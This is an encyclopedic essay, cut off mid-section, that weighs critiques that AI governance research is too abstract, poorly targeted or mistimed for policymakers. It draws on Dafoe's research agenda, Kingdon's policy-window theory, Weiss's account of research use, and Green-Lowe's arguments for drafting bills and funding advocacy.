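# Critiques that AI governance research misses policymakers' needs and policy windows

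## What AI governance agendas set out to do and how research reaches law

AI governance means the norms, laws and institutions that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence (AI), together with the research meant to improve them. Since 2018 researchers have published research agendas for the field, which list the questions they propose to work on and explain why they chose them. Critics say the work that followed did little for policymakers. They argue variously that it was too abstract to act on, answered questions no official had asked, came at the wrong time, or took people and money that were needed more for persuasion. Defenders reply that the research trained experts and developed ideas that later appeared in law, including rules that apply only to AI models trained with more than a stated amount of computation.

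In this dispute, "policymakers" means anyone who makes, drafts or carries out public rules, or who directly advises those who do. It includes committee aides who redraft clauses as well as ministers and members of Congress. "Governance" is broader. The political scientist Allan Dafoe, in *AI Governance*, the opening chapter of *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, stresses that it consists of much more than the acts of governments, since norms and institutions come from every part of society. A paper on how AI companies should run their own safety reviews therefore counts as AI governance research, and the complaint that it is useless to Congress may be true but irrelevant.

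### What the agendas contain

Dafoe gave an early overview of the field in *AI Governance: A Research Agenda* (2018), written at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He argued that the work was urgent partly because government and company leaders were already asking for policy guidance, while scholars paid the subject almost no attention. In the preface, though, he addressed researchers and told them not to expect strong advice about what to work on first. He said he focused on extreme risks because he was writing for scholars, policymakers and philanthropists who already prioritized those risks. That group is probably much smaller than the group of leaders who wanted guidance.

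The agenda has three clusters, which Dafoe explains by comparing AI governance to building a new city. Builders first need to know the price and strength of steel. The counterpart for AI is the "technical landscape", which covers what advanced systems could do, when they might arrive, and what goes into making them. Questions in this cluster include "What are the key categories of input to AI R&D" (Dafoe suggests computing power, talent, data, insight and money) and whether anyone can measure how those inputs are distributed and how fast they change.

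A city also has developers, residents and businesses who want different things and can hurt one another. "AI politics" covers the same sort of conflict among firms, governments, publics and researchers. Dafoe thinks its most important part may be international security, and asks, for example, "What are the conditions that could spark and fuel an international AI race?" The remaining cluster, "AI ideal governance", corresponds to the city's master plan. Its central question is "What would we cooperate to build if we could?"

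Some of these questions are closer to law than others. The one about inputs has a factual answer, and Dafoe cites an estimate that the computation used to train leading AI applications was doubling every three and a half months. A government can measure a quantity like that and base a rule on it. The question about races requires history and theory. For the question about what to build, Dafoe turns to ethics, psychology and the design of constitutions, and he concedes that this cluster is the least developed of the three, both in his document and in the field.

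He comes closest to designing an institution when he discusses how countries might avoid a race. In a single paragraph, he sketches four international bodies of increasing strength: an agency that sets safety standards, one that also rules on violations and authorises sanctions, one that can enforce compliance itself, and one that controls the dangerous technology outright. Most of what follows is questions, such as whether great powers would ever give up enough authority to an inspection agency.

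Dafoe advises researchers choosing a topic to look for questions that are important, tractable and neglected. A question may count as important because it directly informs an urgent policy decision, or equally because it turns up a consideration that changes the whole picture. His simplest rule of thumb is to begin with whatever ideas grab you most and "start furiously working". This is a sensible way to get clever people into an empty field, but they could follow it without ever talking to an official.

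Dafoe seems to have noticed a gap, and his 2019 slides, *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance*, added a fourth area, "Policy", which he defined as turning long-term goals into concrete near-term actions. His example was the Windfall Clause, a commitment to share a company's profits with all of humanity once they pass a very high level, such as a trillion dollars a year. The outline covers whether such a commitment would be legal, who would receive the money and how to introduce it.

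Six years after Dafoe's agenda, Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2024) took a narrower subject in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*. They group the agenda with overviews that deal mainly with social and political challenges. In their view, these overviews show why technical tools are needed but do not supply them. Their paper sorts open problems by six capacities that a regulator or outside body might want: assessing AI systems, getting access to them, verifying claims about them, securing them, translating legal goals into technical requirements, and monitoring the wider industry. It also sorts the problems by whether these capacities apply to data, computing power, models and algorithms, or deployment. The problems listed under verification of computing power, for instance, include how to confirm where a chip is and what kind of work it is doing.

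This is much more specific than asking what humanity would cooperate to build, but it is still not a set of bills. A research question can be precise enough for an engineer without containing a proposal a legislator could vote on. Reuel and colleagues wrote for technical researchers and their funders, with a two-page policy brief attached. They decline to say which governance measures are desirable, and they describe many of the tools as hypothetical.

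In *Advanced AI Governance* (2023), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas sorts the field's literature by purpose. Problem-clarifying work examines the challenges governments and others face, such as how soon powerful systems will arrive, who will build them and how hard they will be to control. Option-identifying work lists the actors who could respond, the levers each holds, and the ways others might influence them. Prescriptive work sets priorities and recommends particular measures, such as a licensing regime or a new international institution. Maas reports that most of the field's substantive work has gone into reducing uncertainty about the problem, and that there is less organised literature on drafting concrete proposals.

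That finding supports the critics, but Maas estimates that the review captures at best about 70% of the relevant research and notes that a significant portion of key work is unpublished. Memos written for a single official typically stay unpublished, so the public literature may make the field look more abstract than it was, though it is hard to know by how much.

### How a proposal gets its chance

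The best-known account of how ideas reach government is John Kingdon's, which he developed in 1984 from a study of US federal policy. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) explain in *Multiple streams analysis* that Kingdon treated noticing a problem, producing options and choosing one as separate "streams", which can run in any order and mostly independently. He rejected the sequence people tend to imagine, in which officials notice a problem, ask the bureaucracy for options and then pick the best.

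In the problem stream, attention moves quickly and not very fairly. Officials could worry about many things but take only a few seriously. A disaster may push an issue up the list, but often only if it confirms a worry people already had. For example, *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) reports a study by Schiff which found that public discussion of AI on social media leads congressional attention only when it concerns economics. Discussion of AI ethics had no such effect.

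Proposals develop slowly in the policy stream. Researchers, congressional staff, budget offices and interest groups float ideas, then criticise and revise them until they become acceptable, a process Kingdon called softening. To survive, a proposal has to be technically workable, affordable, compatible with the values of the specialists who discuss it, acceptable to the public or an important part of it, and likely to find a receptive politician.

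The politics stream consists of elections, changes of government, interest-group pressure and shifts in the national mood. It determines whether anyone in power has a motive to act.

A policy window is the short period when the three streams meet: people recognise a problem, a workable proposal is available, and those in power want to adopt it. Most windows close before anyone uses them. Attention tends to shift before people can draft a proposal, so it usually has to exist beforehand. Kingdon wrote that "advocates lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand". He called the people who connect the streams policy entrepreneurs. They may be visible lobbyists or elected politicians, but also analysts or academics.

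Cairney and Zahariadis describe a comparison of privatisation in Britain, France and Germany that shows how this works. The streams had to come together in all three countries, but did so differently in each. In Britain, the problem was that a new government did not want to invest in nationalised industries. The proposal was to sell them, which was easier for telecommunications than for railways, so the same political will produced different results. The French government justified its sales more by the need for competition. In Germany, the task was smaller because the state held only minority stakes in many companies, and the window was linked to the reunification of East and West.

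Kingdon's account partly supports both sides of the argument about AI governance. It supports the defenders in that work nobody requested is not necessarily wasted, because an official who finally wants a solution has no time to start from scratch. There is even some reason to think that politicians give a problem sustained attention only when they know a solution exists. But to be useful when the window opens, the work has to be a proposal that has already gone through softening, which rules out lists of questions and papers that end by calling for further work.

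Later scholars have shown that an open policy window guarantees less than Kingdon's account suggests. Signé describes a model by Herweg and colleagues with two windows, one for getting a proposal onto the agenda and another for getting it adopted. Veto powers and party numbers matter much more in the second. Øvald revised the model further and argued that the agenda stage often produces a vague commitment, whose details different people then negotiate. An idea can therefore win specialists' support and appear in speeches but still fail in committee.

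The theory of policy windows is also difficult to use as evidence. Signé notes a long-standing criticism that it is so flexible that scholars disagree about whether it makes testable predictions or just describes. After a bill passes or fails, it is easy to say that the window was open or had closed. The temptation to do this is strong for 2022 to 2024, when AI rose quickly on government agendas.

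### What it means to use research

Even when a paper reaches an official at the right moment, it can be unclear what counts as using it. Carol Weiss, an American scholar who spent much of her career studying research use, distinguished seven meanings of the term in a 1979 article, which AcaWiki's *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* summarises. Three of them matter most for AI governance.

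Most people picture the use of research as instrumental, meaning that research settles a decision someone has to make. Weiss thought this happened occasionally and mainly for small, narrow decisions. It requires a well-defined decision and people with the authority to make it. The outcome must depend at least partly on information, and somebody must have worked out which information is missing. The findings must then be clear and well supported, fit the actual choice, arrive while officials are considering it, make sense to them, and not offend strong political interests. The lack of any one of these conditions can prevent instrumental use.

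In conceptual use, research changes how officials think about a subject without determining any particular decision, as its concepts and generalisations spread through informed circles. Weiss called this enlightenment and believed that most social research that affects policy does so in this way. Defenders of AI governance research tend to claim this kind of influence, as Dafoe did in 2020. Weiss also had concerns about it, because wrong ideas spread by the same route as right ones, sensational findings crowd out careful ones, and important work may never get noticed.

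Political use means using research to support a position one already holds, so the research does not change its users' minds. Weiss did not scorn this use, because a study has a better chance of affecting the outcome when committed partisans take it up.

The William T. Grant Foundation's *Conceptual Use of Research Evidence May Be More Common Than You Think* describes a study of 786 congressional texts on childhood obesity (bills, hearings and floor debates) from 2000 to 2014. The researchers found 6,684 uses of research evidence and classed 68% as conceptual, 13% as instrumental and 12% as tactical, their word for justifying existing preferences. At first glance, this seems encouraging for anyone whose work changes how people think.

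The researchers inferred conceptual use when a speaker gave the evidence before the conclusion, and suspected tactical use when the conclusion came first, but a senator who made up her mind last year can still begin with the evidence. They also found that 73% of the conceptual uses, or about half of all the uses they counted, involved an attempt to persuade other policymakers. Weiss herself was more pessimistic about legislatures. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Evaluation’s Impact*, the notes of a 2007 class with her, records her view that politicians most commonly use research to back an existing position, and that enlightenment is much rarer in Congress than in the bureaucracy. The two accounts are partly about different things, but neither gives much support to the idea that a good paper normally settles a decision.

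### Four complaints that are easy to confuse

People who say that AI governance research "isn't useful to policymakers" may mean any of the following:

1. The research is too abstract. An official who read it and believed every word would still not know what to do.
2. It answers unasked questions. The work may be precise, but no policymaker needs that answer for a decision.
3. It is mistimed. It arrives after the decision, or so early that nobody has it to hand when the decision comes.
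4. It is overfunded relative to advocacy. More money or staff would achieve more if it went to advocates, people whose job is to persuade policymakers or the public to adopt a measure.

Weiss anticipated these complaints fairly closely in her conditions for instrumental use. The conditions are separate, so a paper can meet some and miss others. For example, diplomats drafting an international declaration on AI might ask a scholar for advice and receive, within the week, an essay on the values that global institutions ought to embody. The essay would be requested and timely, but too abstract, because it would contain nothing they could put into the declaration.

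The Windfall Clause has the opposite fault. It specifies a mechanism, a threshold and a list of legal issues, but what to do with a trillion dollars of annual profit is not a question that an aide with a hearing next week on AI and hiring has asked. Whether the clause is also mistimed depends on what happens later, because in Kingdon's account a proposal can exist for years before the problem it addresses becomes urgent.

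Research can also meet policymakers' needs in every respect except timing. Reuel and colleagues point to watermarking, which places a signal in AI-generated content that people cannot perceive but a detection program can. Policymakers in several jurisdictions took up the idea before it was clear whether existing methods could do what they wanted. A careful test of those methods is concrete and answers a question officials plainly have, but it is late if it comes out after they have committed to watermarks.

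The fourth complaint would still apply even if every paper were concrete, wanted and prompt. Weiss studied such a case outside AI. DARE, a programme in which police officers taught American schoolchildren to refuse drugs, ran at its height in well over half of US school districts. Randomised evaluations in four states all found that the children were no less likely to use drugs as teenagers. The finding was clear, available to officials and about a programme they were running. Many districts still kept DARE for years, partly because they liked the relationship it built between pupils and the police. A lot of them cut back some eight years after the first results, partly because teenage drug use no longer looked like a crisis. Another evaluation would hardly have speeded this up, whereas a persuasive campaign might have, though the case cannot prove it.

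Even so, advocacy and research overlap more than the fourth complaint suggests. Weiss observed that politicians listen to lobbyists more readily than to researchers, partly because they know a lobbyist's bias and can allow for it. They also expect lobbyists not to mislead them, since that would damage the lobbyists' credibility. Another reason she gave is that lobbyists say exactly how the legislation should change. Some of what looks like a shortage of persuasion may therefore be a shortage of specific research. Judging whether a field spends too much on papers requires knowing what its next researcher would otherwise have done, which can't be learned from reading the papers.

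## The claim that the research is too abstract to act on

Jason Green-Lowe set out this complaint at length in *An Activist View of AI Governance* (2025), a sequence of seven online posts. He was then executive director of the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a small Washington organisation that lobbied Congress for binding safety rules on the most advanced AI. CAIP needed about $1.6 million a year and had about $150,000 left, because many of the donors who usually fund AI safety work had turned it down. The sequence opened with a plea for donations, but too little money came in, and Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* soon reported that CAIP had shut down.

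Green-Lowe therefore had an interest in concluding that funders should spend less on research and more on groups like his. He also knew things about Congress that most researchers don't. By his count, CAIP held 406 meetings with congressional offices in under two years. In December 2024, staff in at least five offices were very surprised to hear that existing whistleblower laws do not cover AI developers. A few months later, the director of a district office asked him for something to help explain what a data centre is. A more careful classification of catastrophic risks would not have helped these people much.

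His argument has five steps:

1. The purpose of AI governance is to change the incentives of the companies that build advanced AI. Only a few people can do that directly, and most of them work in government.
2. Everyone else contributes by making somebody closer to the decision more effective.
3. The value of that help depends on how many people receive it.
4. Few people work close to the decision, while most researchers work several steps away from it.
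5. Most of the research therefore changes very little, and researchers would achieve more by becoming advocates or by drafting policies that advocates can use.

### Levels removed

Green-Lowe measures the distance in "levels removed", using the example of someone training for a marathon. Going for a run is level 0, because it directly prepares the runner. Buying running shoes is level 1, reading reviews of shoes is level 2, and installing a faster browser to read the reviews is level 3. Learning how web pages work, to choose a better browser, is level 4. Each step could help a little, but studying web pages would be a poor way to train for a marathon.

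| Level | Kind of work | Green-Lowe's examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Government action | Passing or enforcing a law that penalises reckless developers |
| 1 | Politics | Meeting officials, suggesting questions for a hearing, suing, organising a boycott |
| 2 | Drafting | Writing a bill, treaty or company charter; polls and legal surveys for advocates |
| 3 | Commentary and new ideas | Arguing about where to set a compute threshold; proposing that governments monitor computing power |
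| 4 | Theorising | Cataloguing risks, forecasting, comparing general approaches |

Green-Lowe's example of good political work is a letter urging California's attorney general to block OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit company. It asked a specific official for a specific action, and if he had agreed, a developer's incentives would have changed immediately. Commentary influences policy much less directly. He thinks it has a measurable effect only if someone has already drafted the proposal under discussion, competent advocates are promoting it, and politicians with some power are listening to those advocates.

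He places most of the AI governance research he has read at level 4. One example is *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, a 55-page paper with about 6 pages of suggestions. Those pages cover several policies for each of four kinds of risk, so none gets much detail. For instance, the paper suggests legal liability for developers but doesn't specify a liability regime. Anyone drafting a bill would need to know, for a start, whether victims must prove that the developer was careless.

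*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a study by the American research organisation RAND, examines whether AI could plausibly cause human extinction through nuclear war, biological weapons or geoengineering. It finds that each is at least possible, although AI would have to overcome large obstacles. Most of its recommendations are for further research. It also favours smaller nuclear stockpiles and better preparation for pandemics, but does not say who should bring these about or how.

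Green-Lowe considers a more charitable reading, in which the RAND study was meant to draw national security experts into the subject so that later policy changes would be easier. He objects that the study seems to address researchers more than officials, and that a paper openly arguing that such experts should work on extinction risk would recruit them more efficiently. The second objection is weaker, because a specialist in nuclear weapons may well trust a recruiting pitch less than a study that takes the obstacles seriously.

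The economist Daron Acemoglu's work is also at level 4 on Green-Lowe's scale, because it has little to do with the incentives of AI developers. But Acemoglu predicted that AI would raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, by about 0.66% over ten years, a concrete number that an official could use to forecast tax revenue. The scale measures distance from the one outcome Green-Lowe cares about most, so a high number doesn't show that a paper is too abstract for any official to use.

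He calls the papers he criticises excellent academic research and says they are typical of what he has seen. But he chose them himself, and a handful of examples cannot show what share of the field has the same problem. Maas's finding that most of the field's substantive work goes into reducing uncertainty about the problem is better evidence for the same conclusion.

### The multiplier argument

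Distance alone would not make research a poor investment. Green-Lowe's further claim is that supporting work pays in proportion to the number of people it supports. He imagines a crew with a year to build as many houses as possible on 300 acres. If the crew has 1,000 workers, it makes sense to employ one of them as a full-time surveyor. If it has two, the second should pick up a hammer. With one carpenter and five surveyors, he thinks it would be worth retraining a surveyor even if that took six months, because a second carpenter working for half a year would add more houses than a sixth surveyor working for all of it. (He presumably means the fifth.)

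Suppose each advocate produces one unit of progress on legislation a year, and a drafter makes every advocate 1% more effective. Green-Lowe estimates that the United States has slightly fewer than 60 full-time advocates for AI governance. With 60 advocates, the drafter adds 0.6 units a year, while another advocate would add at least 1. In general, a supporting worker who raises the output of each of A advocates by a fraction e adds e × A units. This is more than another advocate would add only when A is greater than about 1/e, which is 100 advocates in this example. With 1,000 advocates, the same drafter would add 10 units.

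The effect shrinks with each further step. Ten drafters would add 6 units in total. A commentator who made all their drafts 1% more useful would add 0.06 units. Ten such commentators would add 0.6, and a theorist who made all ten of them 1% more useful would add 0.006. On these invented figures, one more advocate is worth more than 150 more theorists.

The result depends heavily on the 1% figure, however. An advocate who has nothing to ask for may become twice as effective when given a decent bill, and a drafter who doubled the output of 60 advocates would add 60 units. Green-Lowe accepts the general point, saying that a fire service without any dispatchers may be useless because its firefighters don't know where to go. When a reader remarked that people often overestimate the leverage of work far from the goal, Green-Lowe agreed but replied that such work sometimes has enormous leverage.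 His example was the first study of which curable diseases are neglected, if a million doctors, nurses and epidemiologists could use it. The 200th study of AI risks has little leverage if only 60 advocates can benefit. He added that he did not insist on a particular number of levels for any kind of work.

That reply makes the argument more reasonable and narrower. The argument is now only about one more paper of a familiar kind, and it gives no reason to think the first good paper on a subject was a waste.

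Reuse of ideas can also reverse the conclusion. An hour of an advocate's time goes to one meeting, but any number of people can copy a bill or an argument. The commentator in the example added 0.06 units in one year in one country. If the commentary stayed useful for five years in four countries with teams of the same size, it would add 1.2 units, slightly more than one advocate adds in a year. The theorist's work would need about 170 years of such use to do the same, for example ten years in each of 17 countries.

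One of Green-Lowe's own proposals has this structure. He wants a model strict liability law for AI that any state legislature could adopt, under which victims would not have to prove carelessness. Suppose each of the 50 states had only six advocates. A model text that made them all 1% more effective would add 3 units in a year, though almost nothing in any single state.

The potential for reuse does not automatically justify research. A paper has no effect in a state with no advocates, unless an official there picks up the idea unprompted. An advocate's work can last too, since contacts in Congress build up over the years and a law usually stays in force. A paper also has less time to be useful if dangerous AI arrives soon. Green-Lowe says nobody knows whether superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, will arrive in 2027, 2037 or 2047. The multiplier argument is much stronger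 if it arrives in 2027 than if it arrives in 2047.

### Orphaned policies

If the field has too many thinkers for its few advocates, it should have a pile of ideas that nobody has taken any further. Green-Lowe calls these orphaned policies, and one of his posts is a catalogue of eleven:

- a windfall clause for AI companies' profits
- a waiver of antitrust law for talks between companies on safety standards
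- strict liability for harm caused by AI
- easier visas for AI researchers
- compulsory insurance for developers
- public grants for safety research
- an international hotline for AI emergencies
- compute monitoring, in which governments keep track of large clusters of AI chips
- a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, or a boycott of their makers
- industry standards with some check on whether companies follow them
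- guaranteed access to AI models for outside safety researchers

He offers these as a sample of the backlog, and invites readers to tell him about drafting work he has missed.

The work needed to make an idea usable is sometimes very small. Competing companies are normally not allowed to meet to agree on changes to their business, which gives a nervous executive an excuse to forbid talks about safety. A letter from the Justice Department promising not to prosecute such talks could remove that excuse. To Green-Lowe's knowledge, nobody had written a sample letter, let alone asked the responsible official to sign it.

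The 2020 windfall clause proposal was more developed. It included a possible schedule of payments, similar to tax brackets, but no wording that a company could add to its charter or bylaws. Green-Lowe suggests that someone find out which corporate document needs changing, write the amendment, and send it to companies with a request to adopt it or explain why they won't.

The gap is harder to fill for compulsory insurance. CAIP's co-founder strongly supported the idea, but the organisation never satisfactorily settled how much cover a developer should have to buy. A bill would also need rules on deductibles, which harms a policy may exclude, and who pays if one very large claim bankrupts the insurer. Green-Lowe recommends studying how the insurance industry handles these questions, then sending a sample policy to an insurer or actuary to see whether they would price it.

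On compute monitoring, Green-Lowe credited Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* with useful detail on how often inspections would be needed, but it remained unclear who would inspect, what the penalties would be and who would pay for hardware changes. Several academics had discussed chips that report their location or that a government could switch off remotely, but he knew of no concrete estimate of what such features would cost or how long they would take to develop.

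A corporate lawyer could probably write the windfall amendment from existing knowledge, but working out the insurance minimum and the cost of chip features would require new research. Much of the catalogue therefore consists of requests for research that is duller and more specific than the field usually produces. This is consistent with the complaint about abstraction, but it fits less well with Green-Lowe's suggestion that the field already knows enough.

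It also doesn't clearly separate drafting from commentary. He puts arguments about where to set a compute threshold at level 3, but choosing the minimum insurance for a bill would be drafting, at level 2. Both tasks require finding a defensible number for a law. CAIP employed a technical specialist who helped choose the thresholds in its own bill.

A number can be specific enough to put into a treaty and still be poorly justified. Green-Lowe discusses a suggestion by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that countries ban autonomous weapons weighing less than 400 grams, to prevent swarms that hunt people while still allowing weapons that destroy tanks. Green-Lowe suspects that the figure comes from the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which dealt with exploding musket balls, so it might have no technical justification.

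One reader of the catalogue objected that a field ought to propose far more policies than it drafts. The reader expected a few policies to produce most of the benefit and some promising ones to turn out useless or harmful, and so thought it made sense to discard ideas at every stage. The reader, who went through the list quickly and disclaimed professional expertise, judged only the antitrust waiver, the hotline and compute monitoring robustly good and important. The reader thought easier visas might help spies and insurance might make companies more careless.

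Green-Lowe answered that he did not mind the community proposing five or ten times as many ideas as it drafted, but objected to it spending five or ten times as long on proposing as on drafting, since drafting an idea ought to take longer than having it. This is a better version of his complaint because it does not treat every undrafted idea as a failure. But it leaves out the work of testing an idea before drafting it. Finding out whether insurance makes developers careless takes much longer than thinking of insurance, and on his scale that work counts as commentary.

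The two of them disagree mainly about how bad a plausible policy can be. Green-Lowe believes that almost any AI governance policy would be a major improvement on having none. If so, there is little point in spending a year comparing options, and advocates should push for as many reasonable policies as they can. But if two of the eleven policies would do harm, a year spent identifying them could be more useful than drafting all eleven. Green-Lowe argues that requiring developers to check with somebody else, such as an auditor or an insurer, before they release a very expensive model is a safe bet. That argument applies to compulsory insurance but not to easier visas.

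### Drafting actual text

Green-Lowe's main advice to researchers is to write the policy themselves, with numbers, names and mechanisms. He says this is easier than they think. A $50 textbook teaches the style, existing company documents can serve as templates, and a useful bill may be only three pages long. Formatting errors matter little because the lawyers in Congress's Office of Legislative Counsel put members' bills into proper form.

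CAIP had followed this advice. *RTFB* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2024) reproduced CAIP's announcement of the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, a model bill that any member of Congress could take up. CAIP's April 2025 revision of the bill would require private audits of the most advanced AI systems and let a small new government office block a release if it found the audit inadequate.

People who discussed the bill with CAIP kept asking which Cabinet department would run the new office. The staff had no answer at first, so they studied how the Departments of Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security were organised. They also talked to employees of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Commerce's technical standards agency. They learned that NIST was not a regulator and did not want to enforce AI safety rules. CAIP concluded that Commerce would need a separate regulatory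 office, and Senator Mitt Romney proposed the same arrangement in December 2024.

This is Green-Lowe's best evidence for drafting bills. A researcher can write a long paper on whether governments should license AI without knowing which agency would run the licensing office, but someone writing a bill has to choose one. They can't learn from a literature review that the obvious agency doesn't want the job.

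Green-Lowe does not require legal language in every case. His model of a good policy paper is *An Early Warning System for AI*, from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a Washington think tank. The paper provides a budget, a staffing estimate and an administrative home for the new office, and says who would do what at each step. A legislator who liked the proposal could hand it to the Office of Legislative Counsel and get a bill back. Green-Lowe wants the same precision elsewhere. For example, he wants a researcher who thinks the government could make owners of advanced chips register them to say which department would collect the reports, how many people it would hire and which chips the requirement would cover.

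Some researchers avoid recommendations like these because US tax law limits how much lobbying a charity may do. Green-Lowe thinks these researchers are too timid. The law permits nonpartisan research that argues for a position, as long as it presents the facts fully enough for readers to form their own opinion.

His approval of the FAS paper weakens his claim that staff cannot use an idea that hasn't been drafted as a bill. He says politicians are too busy to turn an abstract idea into law by themselves, and he estimates that an average congressional staffer may have only 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI. These are reasons to give staff something specific, but they don't show that it has to be a bill.

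Green-Lowe's examples are mixed. Romney and three other senators published a two-page framework in April 2024 and had turned it into legislation by December. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal published a one-page framework in September 2023, but no bill had followed by the time Green-Lowe wrote. At least 30 countries had called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, yet it seemed to him that none had written the treaty text. But Senator Cotton had introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require export-controlled chips to have location verification within six months of passage. Green-Lowe supported the bill but admitted that it was not totally clear how the verification would work. So congressional offices do sometimes legislate from unfinished ideas, though perhaps they shouldn't. As with watermarks, the law may require the technology before it is ready.

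Writing a bill also invites closer criticism. One reader complained that CAIP's text was too prescriptive, partly because it defined frontier AI by a training compute threshold of 10^26 operations. Ordinary models might eventually exceed that threshold and fall under rules meant for dangerous ones, while more efficient training might let dangerous models stay below it. Green-Lowe replied that, for this reason, page 12 of the bill let the administrator change the thresholds. The reader also worried that the bill's whole method of regulation might go out of date, which adjusting the thresholds would not fix.

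The exchange shows fairly well why drafting is useful. The two could disagree about a specific provision, and one of the objections was answered in the bill's text. Nobody can check a general call to regulate frontier AI in this way. But the reader was doing commentary, and a drafter who wants the bill to last needs people who do that well.

### Other routes to a decision

The levels are based on the assumption that influence passes from theorists to commentators, then to drafters, advocates and finally officials. CAIP's own record doesn't quite fit this sequence. Green-Lowe reports that three congressional offices accepted edits CAIP had suggested to their draft bills, such as changes to increase the powers of a safety office or keep safety officials financially independent. None of the bills passed, but he reasonably counts the edits among CAIP's achievements. His scale puts them at level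 3 at best, because they were comments on somebody else's proposal. Yet CAIP's staff gave them directly to the people writing the bills, so they had few steps to pass through.

Readers raised another awkward case, *AI 2027*, a detailed story about how AI might develop over the next few years. It contained no draft bill, and a forecast belongs at level 4 under the definitions above. One reader pointed out that the US vice president had still read it. The reader attributed its success largely to the research behind it. Green-Lowe replied that the main report was really an advocacy document, since its two endings, one good and one bad, push readers towards government oversight of AI, and the supporting research is on separate pages for those who want it.

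That is a fair description of how *AI 2027* works, but it creates a problem for the scale. If a forecast becomes advocacy because it is vivid enough for a politician to read, then a paper's level depends on its presentation and audience as well as its content. To place a paper, Green-Lowe would have to find out who used it, whereas he mostly judged his examples by reading them and looking for recommendations. But another commenter cautioned that the vice president's attention, though impressive, was still a long way from a change in what the administration did.

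Researchers can also go into government. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* quotes Ben Buchanan, who took leave from his professorship at Georgetown University to work on AI in the Biden White House. He points out that Congress passed a law to bring technical academics into government, and that both Biden and Trump used it to hire AI experts. Researchers who make this move bring what they learned from years of reading and writing, including theory that no advocate would have raised in a meeting. Buchanan's case does not show that his papers changed any decision, and few researchers get such a job.

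Green-Lowe's practical point is still strong despite these exceptions. A paper on an organisation's website does not usually reach policymakers just because it ends with recommendations for them. Sending comments to an agency that has asked for them is a little better, since somebody there has to skim them, although that person may have no say in the decision. He tells researchers who believe they influence policy to ask themselves which officials they have spoken to this month, and whether any of those officials promised to do something differently. He also suggests that an author who has spent four weeks on a paper should spend another eight hours trying to get it to someone with the authority to act on it.

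His questions are a better test than the levels because they concern what officials did with the work. But they can miss research that changes how officials think over several years, which Weiss considered the more common kind of influence. A researcher with that kind of influence and a researcher with none might both truthfully answer that no official had promised anything this month.

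## The claim that researchers answered questions no official had asked

A paper can name a department, a budget and a threshold and still not help anyone in government if no official has a decision that depends on it. This complaint is about how researchers choose their subjects. Dafoe's 2018 advice left them free to choose without consulting officials.

The complaint holds only if the questions in the agendas differ from the questions officials have, and if an answer nobody requested is of little use. There is some evidence on the first premise. The second is harder to defend, because people mean several things by "policymakers' needs".

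### Three meanings of "need"

Some people use "policymakers' needs" to mean what officials ask for. Others mean what officials would use if they had it, or what they will need later, when a law is in force or a crisis has begun. Research can meet one of these needs without meeting the others.

Officials sometimes ask for research they don't intend to use. The National Research Council's *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012) describes organisations that collect information only to persuade others of a conclusion they have already reached, or to delay action. A minister under pressure over AI and jobs might commission a review mainly to postpone a decision by a year. The researcher who writes it would then be answering a question an official had asked, but without influencing policy.

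Officials can also use research they never asked for. The congressional staff who were surprised to hear that whistleblower laws did not cover AI developers did not know to ask for a memo on closing that gap, but they could have used one the same week.

Policymakers' needs change again once a rule has to be enforced. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission about general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations. The drafters needed a number, which they could choose without knowing how an outsider would check whether a company was training such a model. Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024) reported in *Position* that no method for this existed. Research on chips that count their own operations would probably have made little difference to the drafting, but the officials who enforce the rule may need it badly.

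So a critic who shows that no official requested a paper has not yet shown that no official would use it.

### What officials say they want

Most of the evidence comes from outside AI. *A systematic review of barriers to and facilitators of the use of evidence by policymakers* (Oliver, Innvar and colleagues, 2014) collected 145 studies, mostly about health policy, and counted how many mentioned each obstacle. Poor access to research came up in 63 studies. The clarity, relevance or reliability of the findings came up in 54, timing and opportunity in 42, officials' research skills in 26 and cost in 25. Collaboration between researchers and officials was among the factors most often said to help, with 49 mentions.

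Relevance is near the top of the list, which supports the critics. But it shares a category with clarity and reliability, so it is unclear how many of the 54 studies were about researchers who chose the wrong question and how many were about researchers who answered the right one badly. The most common obstacle was getting hold of the research, which may matter less now that more policymakers use AI. Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026) reports a survey of 2,060 US federal policymakers and senior staff in which 27% said that AI informs their perspective on a topic, up from 17% a year earlier and level with experts and web searches. Somebody still has to think of the question, but a chatbot might well summarise a paper that an official would never have found.

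The review is weaker evidence than its size suggests. People with academic affiliations wrote 137 of the 145 study reports, and policymakers co-authored only three. When studies included both groups, researchers often outnumbered the officials. Most studies recorded what people thought about the use of evidence, and only 11 reported direct observations of it. Oliver and colleagues also gave every mention of an obstacle equal weight, so a common complaint ranks above a rare but decisive obstacle.

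LSE's *what do policymakers want* (2014) reports that the political scientists Paul Avey and Michael Desch surveyed 915 people who had held senior national security posts under Bill Clinton and the two Presidents Bush, of whom 234 replied. The gap between what international relations scholars were trying to do and what officials needed was widest at the top of government. It also tended to be wider among more educated officials, possibly because people who have studied advanced methods know the limits of those methods. Esarey's *Which Methodologies Are Useful for Policy-Making?* (2014) reports that respondents found quantitative analysis, formal models and operations research less useful than case studies.

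Good Authority's *measuring what policymakers want from academics* points out that most of these respondents were fairly senior people from the Defense Department, whereas the officials who use scholarship work across government, often at junior levels. Later respondents have been harder to reach. The *Policymaker Report 2022* from TRIP, a survey project that had worked on the earlier study, records replies from 291 of 3,579 people, or about 8%.

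If the preferences Avey and Desch found also apply to AI, a senior official would rather read a history of nuclear inspections than a mathematical model of an AI race. Both could address the same question on Dafoe's agenda, so some research that seems to address the wrong question may instead use a method that officials dislike.

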